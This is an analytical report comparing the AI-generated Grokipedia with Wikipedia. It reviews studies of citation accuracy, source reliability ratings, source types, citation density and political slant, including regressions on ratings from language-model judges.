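The most careful comparison of an AI-written encyclopedia's citations with Wikipedia's is about human genes. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organization, built WikiCrow to search scientific papers, summarize the relevant passages and write an article from them. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared WikiCrow's articles on 240 genes with Wikipedia's. Each WikiCrow article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

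The team gave both sets of statements the same citation format, shuffled them and sent them to four expert researchers, who didn't know where each statement came from. The experts read the sources and graded each statement on whether it had a citation and whether the citation supported it.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded | 189 | 186 |
| Statements left after exclusions | 171 | 169 |
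| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Supported, among those with a citation | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The exclusions include statements whose sources the experts couldn't open. The last row is a version of citation precision that counts statements instead of citations. WikiCrow leads by 14.9 percentage points on this measure, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it was probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

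Skarlinski and colleagues then examined the unsupported statements. In 12 from WikiCrow and 26 from Wikipedia, the text contradicted its sources or went beyond them. In another 10 from WikiCrow and 16 from Wikipedia, the information was probably in a different source from the one cited, or the citation was too broad, such as a link to a database's home page.

The way the team divided up the text probably lowered WikiCrow's count of uncited statements. They ended each WikiCrow statement at a citation or at the end of a paragraph, so an uncited sentence in the middle of a paragraph would become part of a longer statement with a citation, and the experts would not record it as uncited. One bad sentence was also enough to fail a whole statement, so if one encyclopedia's statements were longer, each had more chances to fail.

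The experts also had to accept anything that an undergraduate biology student would know, even if the source didn't state it. Bayer (2024) notes in a review in The Signpost, *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, that this rule is looser than Wikipedia's own standard. The rule applied to both encyclopedias, so it probably raised both scores. Two or more experts graded 40 of the statements, and they agreed on 31 of them.

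The result doesn't extend to Grokipedia. WikiCrow worked from scientific papers on a narrow subject, and Skarlinski and colleagues warn that a model writing without retrieved documents would still invent a lot. Wikipedia's gene articles may also be weaker than its articles on popular subjects. Only 3,639 of 19,255 human protein-coding genes had a Wikipedia article that was more than a stub, and Bayer reports that the volunteer group for gene articles is inactive.

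WikiCrow's measured error rate depends on the scoring method. FutureHouse's *WikiCrow* reported in 2023 that about 9% of an earlier version's statements were incorrect. In the 2024 test, 13.5% of the improved system's statements were unsupported. The later study used outside graders and allowed a statement to include several sentences and sources, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the system had got worse.

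### How often Wikipedia's citations fail

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, tested Wikipedia's citations on a much larger scale. They split 1,485 biographies into atomic claims and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare about 100,000 claims from the main text with the sources. The model found no support for 26.5% of these claims.

That figure covers only sources that are free to read online. If a sentence cites both a website and a book, and only the book contains the claim, the claim counts as unsupported, so the true failure rate for those sentences may be lower. But Walden and colleagues left out sentences with no accessible citation, and they suspect that including every sentence that needs a citation would lower the share that are supported.

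Counting sentence by sentence can also be unfair to Wikipedia. Editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, and they often leave citations out of the introduction because the main text has them. An auditor who expects a citation on every sentence will count these sentences as failures. But Walden and colleagues found that the main text failed to support 19.3% of the claims in the introduction, including many dates and places of birth and death.

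Dead links are a separate problem. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 11% of the reference links in a sample of 50,000 English Wikipedia articles no longer worked, and that 54% of the articles had at least one dead link. Readers can sometimes find an archived copy. Grokipedia should have a smaller share of dead links simply because the site is newer, so a fair comparison would use links that the two encyclopedias added in the same period.

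### Automated citation checkers

An automated checker follows the same steps as a claim-by-claim audit, but looks for the evidence in the cited page. Meta's SIDE (2022), an early system of this kind for Wikipedia, ranked citations by how well they seemed to support the text and searched the web for better ones. For the 10% of citations that SIDE ranked as least likely to support their claims, people preferred its suggestion to the original citation 70% of the time. This shows that SIDE could find useful replacements, but it doesn't measure how often SIDE correctly judged whether a citation supported the text.

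Newer tools use language models more heavily. *Epistemic Substitution* mentions two, VeriCite and CiteEval. VeriCite checks claims against retrieved documents while a model prepares its answer, so it is mainly a way to write better citations. CiteEval grades the citations in a finished answer, taking into account both the documents the system cited and the others it retrieved.

Finding the right passage is hard when the evidence is spread out. A source might give a politician's party in one paragraph and the year of an election in another. Walden and colleagues found that the best search tool they tested missed much more of the evidence when a claim needed two or three sentences to support it. For such claims in the main text, the supporting sentences were an average of 8.7 sentences apart. A checker that misses one of them may reject a good citation.

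People don't agree very well on support either. Walden and colleagues had pairs of people rate 160 claims and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.54 for the people alone and 0.65 with GPT-4o-mini's ratings included. The model was therefore about as consistent with people as they were with each other. But the team had used the same 160 claims to improve the model's instructions, so agreement on new claims may be lower.

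Two language models can also disagree about citations. When *OpenBioRQ* used a second LLM judge, the share judged to cite the wrong source fell from 15.9% to 10.6%, but both judges ranked the three models in the same order. Automated checkers may be more useful for comparing two encyclopedias than for estimating how often either one fails, provided the checker is equally accurate on both.

### How many citations to check

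Suppose an auditor checks 400 citations, ten from each of 40 articles. Citations in the same article tend to pass or fail together, because the same editor or the same run of a model often added them. The within-article correlation measures this tendency. It is 0 if citations from the same article are no more alike than citations from different ones, and 1 if they always have the same result.

For n citations, with m from each article and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent citations that would give the same information is

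n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, this is 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 400 / 1.9, or about 210.

The 95% margin of error for a share p is then 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 210). If 80% of the citations support the text, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for 400 independent citations. The margin is largest when the share is 50%, at 6.8 points, compared with 4.9 for 400 independent citations.

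Comparing two encyclopedias takes a larger sample. If the auditor checks 400 citations from each in this way and about 80% pass, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. That sample would probably be large enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the WikiCrow test, but not a gap of 5 points.

The correlation could be much higher than 0.1. Wiki Education found articles in which nearly every citation failed, and an encyclopedia with many such articles would have strongly clustered errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 citations would be as informative as 73 independent ones, and the margin of error at 80% would be 9.2 points.

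It is better to take one citation from each of 400 articles. This costs little more, because most of the work is in reading the sources. FutureHouse paid its experts $10 for each statement and offered another $10 as a bonus, so 400 citations would cost between $4,000 and $8,000 at those rates. The auditor should then give more weight to citations from articles with more citations. Otherwise, citations from articles with few will count too much, and the result won't be the failure rate for all the encyclopedia's citations.

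## What kinds of sources are cited and how reliable they are

A source can support the sentence that cites it and still be untrustworthy, so auditors also examine the sources themselves. They look at each source's type, such as a newspaper report, court record or social media post, and its reliability rating, which is someone's judgment of how far to trust it. The rating usually applies to a whole website. Neither the type nor the rating shows whether the source supports a particular claim.

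Grokipedia's article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that falsely links many deaths to Bill and Hillary Clinton, shows why the distinction matters. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it cites InfoWars, Alex Jones's conspiracy website, twice. InfoWars has a terrible rating, but its articles are good evidence for one claim in the Grokipedia article, that InfoWars has published lists of the dead, though very poor evidence that anyone was murdered. The Grokipedia article also describes the lists as drawing on public records and witness accounts, and has no warning about the site.

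### Ratings from Wikipedia's own list

Triedman and Mantzarlis looked up the websites that each encyclopedia cites in Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
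| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia footer | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Most citations in both encyclopedias are to sites that aren't on the list. Among citations to sources in the first two categories, 19% of Wikipedia's and 41% of Grokipedia's were to generally unreliable sources.

An encyclopedia can be well sourced and still have a low share of sources rated generally reliable. The list mostly covers news outlets and popular websites, because those are what editors argue about, and it leaves out many scholarly journals. An encyclopedia that replaced newspaper reports with journal articles could therefore lower its share.

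Generally unreliable sources include Facebook, Reddit and Quora, where anyone can post, and most are not conspiracy sites. Among each encyclopedia's 100 most-cited domains, sites with user-generated content received 2.8% of all Grokipedia's citations and 1.5% of all Wikipedia's. That difference could account for up to half of the gap between the two encyclopedias in generally unreliable sources.

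Grokipedia cited X, Musk's social network, about 40,000 more times than Wikipedia did. These citations included 186 to Musk's account, compared with 49 on Wikipedia, and 232 to Grok's account, which Wikipedia never cited. Another 1,050 links led to conversations between X users and Grok. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cited one of these conversations near its start as the source for a sentence about a food contamination scandal. The user had asked Grok to dig up dirt on Verhofstadt, and Grok had described the results as "some solid, some speculative".

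The most notorious source is Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, which Grokipedia cited 42 times and Wikipedia never did. According to Mantzarlis's preview of the study in Indicator, 2.6 million of Grokipedia's citations, or 6.0%, were to generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted sources. That implies a total of about 43 million citations, of which roughly one in a million was to Stormfront. Readers are very unlikely to come across a Stormfront citation by chance, but the 42 citations suggest that xAI had no effective filter against even the most obviously unreliable sites.

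Counting citations also misses Grokipedia's most important source, Wikipedia. More than half of Grokipedia's articles had a footer crediting Wikipedia, but Grokipedia cited Wikipedia and its sister sites only 445 times.

Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service. The paper discloses this and states that the work was independent of both organizations. Anyone can check the counts because the researchers published their data and code, so the conflict of interest matters more for choices such as using Wikipedia's own list as a standard.

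### The effect of a longer reference list

Grokipedia was about nine times as likely as Wikipedia to have a blacklisted source in an article, but part of that difference comes from its longer reference lists. If a share s of all citations are bad and an article has n citations, the chance that it has at least one bad citation is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Here (1 − s) is the chance that one citation is fine, and (1 − s)ⁿ is the chance that all n are.

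Grokipedia had 43 million citations, or about 49 per article. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that this was almost twice Wikipedia's number, so Wikipedia had about 25. They round Grokipedia's share of blacklisted citations to 0.1%, but the 275% increase they report over Wikipedia's 0.04% implies about 0.15%.

| | Share of bad citations | Citations per article | Expected share of articles with a bad citation | Observed |
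|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 25 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Wikipedia with longer reference lists | 0.04% | 49 | 1.9% | |
| Grokipedia | 0.15% | 49 | 7.1% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia's longer reference lists alone would roughly double the share of articles with a blacklisted source. The rest of the ninefold difference comes mainly from Grokipedia citing such sources at a higher rate. The observed shares are lower than the formula predicts, probably because bad citations cluster in the same articles and some articles have far more citations than others.

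They also found that 85.5% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cited at least one generally unreliable source. But an article with 66 citations would have an 86% chance of doing so even if 2.9% of its citations were to such sources, the same rate as on Wikipedia overall. The share of these articles that cited a blacklisted source, 21.7%, is more informative because such sources are so rare on Wikipedia.

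### Is Wikipedia's list a fair standard?

Wikipedia's editors try to follow their own list of source ratings, so Wikipedia would do well on it even if the ratings were arbitrary. To find out whether Grokipedia's sources are worse, an auditor needs ratings made by someone other than Wikipedia's editors.

Triedman and Mantzarlis used scores from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which combined six sets of expert ratings into one score between 0 and 1 for each of 11,520 domains, mostly news sites. Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and InfoWars 0.05.

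Wikipedia also did better on the outside scores. Domains scoring 0.6 or higher received 27.4% of its citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Domains scoring 0.2 or lower received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations (12,522), but that was three times Wikipedia's share.

But Grokipedia's share of good sources was only 22% lower than Wikipedia's by the outside scores, compared with 39% lower by Wikipedia's list. We would expect this difference if the list somewhat favours Wikipedia, though the two sets of ratings also cover different websites.

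Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,071 scored domains that Grokipedia cited but Wikipedia cited at most once. They include Ancient Origins, which critics accuse of promoting pseudoscience (7,665 citations), the Indian right-wing magazine *Swarajya* (6,369) and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* (2,903). The average score across all 1,071 was 0.48, which means many were mediocre rather than terrible.

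### How independent the outside ratings are

None of the six sets of ratings appears to include Wikipedia's list, but they overlap. One comes from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets for accuracy and bias. Another, the Iffy index, lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check considers low-credibility. A third merges several older lists, including Media Bias/Fact Check's, according to Lasser and Rupp's *A collection of domains that spread unreliable information*.

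NewsGuard, a company, had rated the most domains, 8,178, but it restricts publication of its ratings, so Lin and colleagues left them out of the public score. That score depends heavily on the judgment of one organization, Media Bias/Fact Check, because three of the remaining five sets of ratings rely on it at least partly and the other two are small. One of the small sets has 283 domains from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates news articles, and the other has 60 from a panel of eight fact-checkers.

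Many of the scores are also estimates, because Lin and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in missing ratings. At least 1,806 domains had been rated by NewsGuard alone, since the other five sets together list at most 9,714 domains.

Some evidence suggests that different raters would agree on which of two groups uses worse sources. In *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) checked links that members of the US Congress had posted on Twitter, first against NewsGuard's ratings and then against their own merged list. Both showed Republicans linking to untrustworthy sites more often than Democrats, and increasingly so. But the share of Republicans' links that went to such sites in 2020 to 2022 was 5.5% by NewsGuard's ratings and 11.3% by the merged list. Ratings like these are more useful for comparing two encyclopedias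 than for estimating how many bad sources either one has.

Agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared bias. If fact-checkers and Wikipedia's editors all distrust right-wing outlets more than those outlets' accuracy warrants, their ratings will agree and still be unfair. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings can't remove a bias that all the raters share. Right-wing outlets don't always score lower in their data, since the left-wing Daily Kos scored 0.41 and the right-wing Daily Caller 0.47, but two examples can't show whether the scores are fair overall. A better test would be to fact-check random articles from the disputed sites without telling the checkers where the articles came from.

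An auditor can also accidentally reintroduce the circularity by using Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which cover more than 24,000 domains. The scores are not fully independent of Wikipedia, because seven of the lists behind them come from it, including its editors' discussions of reliability in English, French and Swedish.

These ratings all apply to whole websites. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often republish accurate reports from news agencies, and that good newspapers can publish biased articles. A rating is therefore a rough guide to the reliability of any single citation.

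### Eight types of source

In the October 2026 revision of *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert sorted the nearly 600,000 citations in their 1,000 most-revised article pairs into eight types, without judging quality. They had collected the articles in September 2026.

| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% |
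| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate and commercial | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Non-profit organizations and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| User-generated content | 1.4% | 6.6% |

News and academic sources together made up 70% of Wikipedia's citations but only 41% of Grokipedia's. Every other type of source had a larger share on Grokipedia.

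These types are not a ranking, because a source's reliability also depends on the claim it supports. A government census is a better source for a town's population than a newspaper report that repeats the figure. A company's website is a good source for a product's launch date but a poor one for its safety. Still, journals and newspapers usually have someone other than the author check a text before publication. Reddit threads, such as the one Grokipedia cites in its article on the rapper 50 Cent, rarely get that check.

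Academic sources made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia in all four subject areas the researchers compared. The gap was largest in history and society (14% against 36% in the average article) and smallest in science and technology (25% against 35%). In the separate sample of 200 core topics, academic sources made up 35.8% of Grokipedia's citations and 61.8% of Wikipedia's.

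The two encyclopedias differed most in their mix of sources on subjects such as the Holocaust, the American Revolutionary War and George Washington. One possible reason is that much of the best historical writing is in books, which Grok may not be able to open through a web search. The researchers couldn't test explanations like this because xAI hasn't published enough detail about how Grok chooses sources.

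Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, a language model, sorted the citations by type. On a test sample of 400 citations, it agreed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 81.8% of the time. Two people then sorted 200 of the 400. They agreed with each other on 90% of the citations the models had agreed on, but on only 30% of those the models had disagreed on, so many of the hard cases are ambiguous for people too. Sorting mistakes could explain the small difference in opinion sources. They could explain the 17-point gap in academic sources only if they affected one encyclopedia much more than the other. This can't be checked from the published figures, because the researchers reported accuracy by type of source, not by encyclopedia.

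The mix of sources changed modestly in Grokipedia's first year. In 69 articles that the researchers had also collected in November 2025, the share of news sources fell by 3.6 percentage points, the share of reference works rose by 2.5 points, and the share of academic sources rose from 9.9% to 10.4%.

By September 2026, Grokipedia was also citing itself. The researchers found 269 citations to grokipedia.com in 29 of the 1,000 articles. They found none in the 69 articles from November 2025, but this is weak evidence that self-citation was new. If 2.9% of articles had already cited Grokipedia then, a random sample of 69 would still have included none of them 13% of the time.

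### More academic websites but fewer academic citations

Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to contradict the finding about academic sources. They counted 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two, JSTOR and ResearchGate, among Wikipedia's.

The main difference is that Triedman and Mantzarlis counted websites, while *Epistemic Substitution* counted the cited works themselves. About 10% of Wikipedia's citations in the second study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Triedman and Mantzarlis treated these two sites as online portals, but *Epistemic Substitution* classified each book by its content, usually as academic. It also included printed books cited without a link, which can't appear in a ranking of websites.

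Suppose one encyclopedia cites 900 scholarly books through Google Books, and another cites ten papers on each of 19 publishers' websites. A ranking of websites would list 19 academic sites for the second encyclopedia and none for the first, even though the first cites almost five times as many academic works.

The samples also differ, since one study covered nearly all of Grokipedia and the other covered only prominent subjects. Changes to Grokipedia probably explain little of the difference in results, because the share of academic sources in the 69 articles barely changed. Wikipedia's larger academic share is therefore well supported for prominent subjects, but nobody has measured it across ordinary articles by counting individual works.

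### Citations per article and per thousand words

Which encyclopedia cites more may depend on whether you count citations in total or per word. Triedman and Mantzarlis found about twice as many citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, while Mohammadi and Yasseri found about 20 references per thousand words in Grokipedia and 35 in Wikipedia. These findings could both be true of the same articles. If Grok doubled the number of citations in an article but tripled its length, the article would have a third fewer citations per thousand words.

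But the unit is only part of the explanation, because in some samples Grokipedia has fewer citations per article as well.

| Study and sample | Grokipedia text from | Per article, Wikipedia | Per article, Grokipedia | Per thousand words, Wikipedia | Per thousand words, Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis, nearly all articles | October 2025 | about 25 | about 49 | not reported | not reported |
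| Mohammadi and Yasseri, 17,790 most-edited | November 2025 | roughly 220 | roughly 150 | 35 | 20 |
| *Epistemic Substitution*, 1,000 most-revised | September 2026 | 337 | 257 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

The per-article figures in the second row are estimates based on the average lengths and densities. The other figures aren't perfectly comparable either, because *Epistemic Substitution* counts each work cited in a Wikipedia footnote as a separate citation.

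The choice of articles explains most of the disagreement. Wikipedia's most-edited articles have very long reference lists, built up over years of argument between editors, while its ordinary articles have short ones. The number of citations varies much less between Grokipedia articles, so Grokipedia has more citations than Wikipedia on ordinary subjects and fewer on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors have worked on most. The version of Grokipedia matters less, since the first two studies collected their articles within weeks of each other and still got opposite results for citations per article.

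Longer text isn't the only reason for Grokipedia's lower density, since even its near-copies of Wikipedia articles had fewer references than the originals.

The choice of articles can also reverse the effect of longer reference lists. If 0.04% of each encyclopedia's citations were to blacklisted sources, an article with 337 citations would have a 12.6% chance of including one, and an article with 257 would have a 9.8% chance. An auditor who checked only the most-revised articles and counted those citing a blacklisted source would rank Grokipedia ahead of Wikipedia, even though their citations were equally good.

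## Political and ideological slant

Even an accurate, well-sourced article can be slanted. Slant is a consistent tendency to favour one side through wording, selection, emphasis or choice of sources. One unfair sentence may be an accident, so auditors look for a pattern across many articles.

| Form of slant | Example | How an auditor can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Using one side's name for a disputed policy | Count partisan phrases, or have a language model classify each sentence |
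| Selection | Leaving out that a shipyard was bankrupt before the mayor closed it | Compare the claims in a matched pair |
| Emphasis | Putting a scandal in the introduction instead of near the end | Record where each fact appears and how much space it gets |
| Sources | Citing mainly newspapers that support one party | Average the political lean of the cited outlets |

Slant can appear in wording, as in a sentence about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio. Wikipedia states that in April 2019 he signed a bill prohibiting abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, had a language model estimate the probability that the author of each sentence supports conservatives. The estimate was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

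The added phrase is true, but "pro-life" is the name that opponents of abortion chose for themselves. Both sentences also use "fetal heartbeat", a term that supporters of such bills prefer and many doctors reject so early in pregnancy. Comparing the two encyclopedias can't reveal a slant they share.

### Balance between sides or proportion to the evidence

To measure slant, an auditor needs a definition of neutrality. Neutrality can mean balance, where an article treats both sides equally, or proportion, where it gives each view as much weight as the evidence for it deserves.

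Giving opposing views equal space misleads readers when a scientific question is settled. For example, the evidence that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming is overwhelming. An article that gave equal space to people who deny this would leave readers thinking that scientists are evenly divided. A proportionate article would state the cause as fact and briefly describe the denial as a view that the evidence contradicts.

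Gun control is harder because it involves both facts and values. Wikipedia's article on it cites a 2017 study which found that making buyers wait a few days for a gun reduces gun homicides by roughly 17%. The weight this finding deserves depends on the study's quality and on other research, so the right test is whether the article covers it in proportion to the evidence. But the article also describes the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that gun control may be wrong even if it works, because people have a right to own guns for self-defence. Homicide statistics can't settle that question, so a neutral article should explain the main moral positions fairly without favouring one.

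Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule differs slightly from both definitions because it weights views by their prominence in reliable sources. This gives nearly the same result as weighting by evidence on climate change, but on the morality of gun control it reproduces the mix of opinions among people who get published, which may differ from the public's.

Automated measures of slant usually ignore these distinctions. In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl and colleagues used a classifier that labelled the sentence about the 17% reduction "left" and the one about Huemer's argument "right". An encyclopedia could therefore move towards the political centre on this measure by deleting an accurate research finding. An article's score alone doesn't prove that it is neutral or slanted.

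Shane Greenstein, an economist who has studied slant in Wikipedia, told Kellogg Insight in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* that Wikipedia's neutrality was "much more of an article of faith" than something anyone had tested, and that testing it required a benchmark. Most researchers use a second encyclopedia as the benchmark so that they don't have to define perfect neutrality. This comparison can show which encyclopedia leans further in a given direction, but not which is closer to the truth.

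### Partisan phrases in Britannica and Wikipedia

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with Britannica on US politics, using about 4,000 articles. They looked for phrases that one party uses more than the other. For example, Republicans tend to call a tax on inheritances the "death tax", while Democrats call it the "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican.

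They defined bias as the absolute value of slant, its size regardless of direction. An encyclopedia with two articles, one with a slant of −0.2 and the other +0.2, has an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.2. The slants cancel out across the whole work, but someone who reads only one of the articles still gets a slanted account.

Wikipedia's articles were more slanted towards Democratic views than Britannica's, and also more biased. But they tended to be longer, and bias per word hardly differed between the two, so this comparison, like the one for errors, depends on the unit of measurement.

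The difference in bias within a pair was smaller when the Wikipedia article had more revisions. This suggests that editors with different views correct one another, but heavily revised articles may also differ from others in subject or age. Greenstein and Zhu had earlier studied Wikipedia alone and found that revision hardly changed the slant of existing articles, according to Wikipedia's article on its own ideological bias. The average slant moved towards the centre mainly because editors added new articles with the opposite slant.

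Counting phrases is transparent and easy to repeat, but it can't distinguish using a phrase from reporting that others use it. For example, a good article on inheritance tax has to mention that opponents call it the death tax. The method also misses slant that doesn't involve partisan vocabulary, such as leaving out a politician's main achievement.

### Sentiment towards public figures in Wikipedia

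To study how Wikipedia writes about people and institutions on each side of politics, Rozado (2024) collected passages mentioning 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly the names of public figures, and had language models label the sentiment of each mention as positive, neutral or negative.

A 2024 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia associated right-of-centre figures with "somewhat more negative sentiment" than left-of-centre ones (quoted in National Review). The pattern appeared among US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress and state governors, and among leaders of other Western countries. The report also found that language models linked left-leaning terms with joy more often than right-leaning ones.

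A review in The Signpost (2024) pointed out that the think tank may have commissioned the report and that its staff seem to have helped write it. The reviewer still took it seriously because Rozado described the data and methods in some detail.

A more basic problem is that sentiment depends on events as well as slant. "Richard Nixon resigned to avoid impeachment" is a negative sentence about a Republican, but a neutral encyclopedia has to include something like it. One scandal can't explain a difference that recurs across so many groups of politicians, but sentiment alone can't show how much of it comes from what the politicians did, how newspapers covered it or how Wikipedia's editors wrote it up. Running the same analysis on Britannica would help, since both encyclopedias describe the same events.

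Rozado also found roughly three times as many mentions of the far right as of the far left in English Wikipedia, according to AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news outlets. This finding is even harder to interpret, because it could reflect slant or there could be more far-right parties and movements to write about.

### Four language models as judges of neutrality

Vlahos and colleagues asked language models directly whether each article was neutral. The articles covered 1,394 politicians who had served in a government between 2016 and 2023. The politicians came from 145 countries, most often Britain (86), the United States (75) and India (62). The researchers downloaded both sets of articles on 26 March 2026, so the Grokipedia texts probably date from after that month's apparent rewrite.

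They took each politician's ideology from V-Party, a dataset in which experts score political parties. This avoids having language models define the ideologies whose treatment they then judge. Each politician got their party's scores on nine scales:

- economic position, from left to right
- support for LGBT equality
- support for women's equal participation in the labour market
- openness to immigration
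- cultural inclusivity, meaning opposition to the idea that one nation or group is superior
- secularism
- commitment to political pluralism and free elections
- avoidance of populist rhetoric
- avoidance of clientelism, the practice of giving voters targeted benefits in return for support

Individual politicians can disagree with their parties, which makes these scores imprecise.

Four LLM judges (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) then rated every article once on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

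| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Average | 61.0% | 70.3% |

On average, the four judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four, including Grok, the model that wrote Grokipedia, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia.

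Vlahos and colleagues conclude that both encyclopedias portray politicians favourably overall. That conclusion holds for Grokipedia with every judge, but for Wikipedia it depends on Claude, whose average rating was about +0.27. The other three judges' averages for Wikipedia were slightly below zero.

### What the regression shows

To find out which politicians each encyclopedia favours, Vlahos and colleagues subtracted the Grokipedia rating from the Wikipedia rating for each politician and judge. They then used linear regression to estimate how this difference depends on ideology:

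Wikipedia rating − Grokipedia rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉

The x's are the nine ideology scores, rescaled so that 0 is the average for politicians in the sample and 1 is one standard deviation above that average. Each β is the change in the difference when one score rises by one standard deviation and the other eight stay the same. The researchers also ran a separate regression for each encyclopedia.

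| Ideology score | Effect on Wikipedia rating | Effect on Grokipedia rating | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic right | −0.005 | +0.221 | −0.226 |
| LGBT equality | +0.077 | −0.095 | +0.172 |
| Political pluralism | +0.038 | +0.119 | −0.081 |
| Women's labour equality | +0.005 | −0.050 | +0.055 |
| Anti-clientelism | −0.026 | +0.023 | −0.048 |
| Anti-populism | −0.025 | −0.066 | +0.041 |
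| Cultural inclusivity | −0.024 | −0.047 | +0.023 |
| Openness to immigration | +0.036 | +0.026 | +0.010 |
| Secularism | −0.041 | −0.040 | 0.000 |

Only the differences in the first four rows are statistically significant.

The largest shift is for economic position. For the average politician, Grokipedia's article is 0.165 points more favourable than Wikipedia's. If the politician's party is one standard deviation further to the economic right, the gap grows by 0.226, to 0.391. If the party is one standard deviation further left, Wikipedia's article is slightly more favourable, by 0.061. A shift of 0.226 equals 23 ratings in every 100 moving up by one step, for example from neutral to "somewhat biased in favor". Nearly all of the shift comes from Grokipedia, because Wikipedia's ratings barely change with economic position.

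Wikipedia instead favours politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and, more weakly, immigration. Its largest coefficient, 0.077, is about a third the size of Grokipedia's for the economic right. Grokipedia also treats politicians from strongly democratic parties more favourably, so it doesn't favour everything associated with the right.

The regressions explain 22.0% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 5.9% in Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues attribute these shares to ideology, but each regression also includes the judge's identity, and Claude's ratings differ greatly from the other judges'. Because every judge rated every article, the published averages can be used to separate the two influences. Differences between judges account for about 7 percentage points of Grokipedia's 22.0% and 4 of Wikipedia's 5.9%. Ideology explains the remainder, about 15% of the variation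 for Grokipedia and less than 2% for Wikipedia.

The published figures therefore understate the contrast between the encyclopedias. Even so, a party's ideology only weakly predicts how favourable any single Grokipedia article will be.

### How far to trust the judges

The judges agreed much more on which encyclopedia was more neutral than on how many articles were biased. Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25% of articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, though their ratings were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement.

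The headline percentages depend on the choice of judges. Without Claude as a judge, the share of articles rated biased would fall to 23.7% for Grokipedia and 17.9% for Wikipedia, and the gap between them would narrow from 9.2 percentage points to 5.8.

The definition of neutrality in the judges' instructions was modelled on Wikipedia's rule, which could favour Wikipedia. To check this, Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and had the judges rate 100 of the pairs again. The judges gave exactly the same rating 86.25% of the time, and 93.8% of the ratings kept the same direction (favourable, unfavourable or neutral).

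This shows that the results don't depend on the wording of the definition. But the new instructions still described a neutral article as one with "balanced treatment of controversies" and a neutral tone, and the models have probably learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality from their training data. A definition from a source critical of Wikipedia would have been a harder test. Vlahos and colleagues don't report whether the gap between the encyclopedias changed under the new instructions.

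The judges may have political leanings. Vlahos and colleagues chose models from three continents for variety, but they cite research that most leading models lean left of centre, with mixed evidence on Grok. Subtracting one article's rating from the other's removes part of this problem. If a judge rates everything about right-wing politicians half a point too high, the error is the same for both articles and cancels out. But if the judge detects praise for right-wing politicians more readily than praise for left-wing ones, some error remains, because the two articles contain different amounts of praise.

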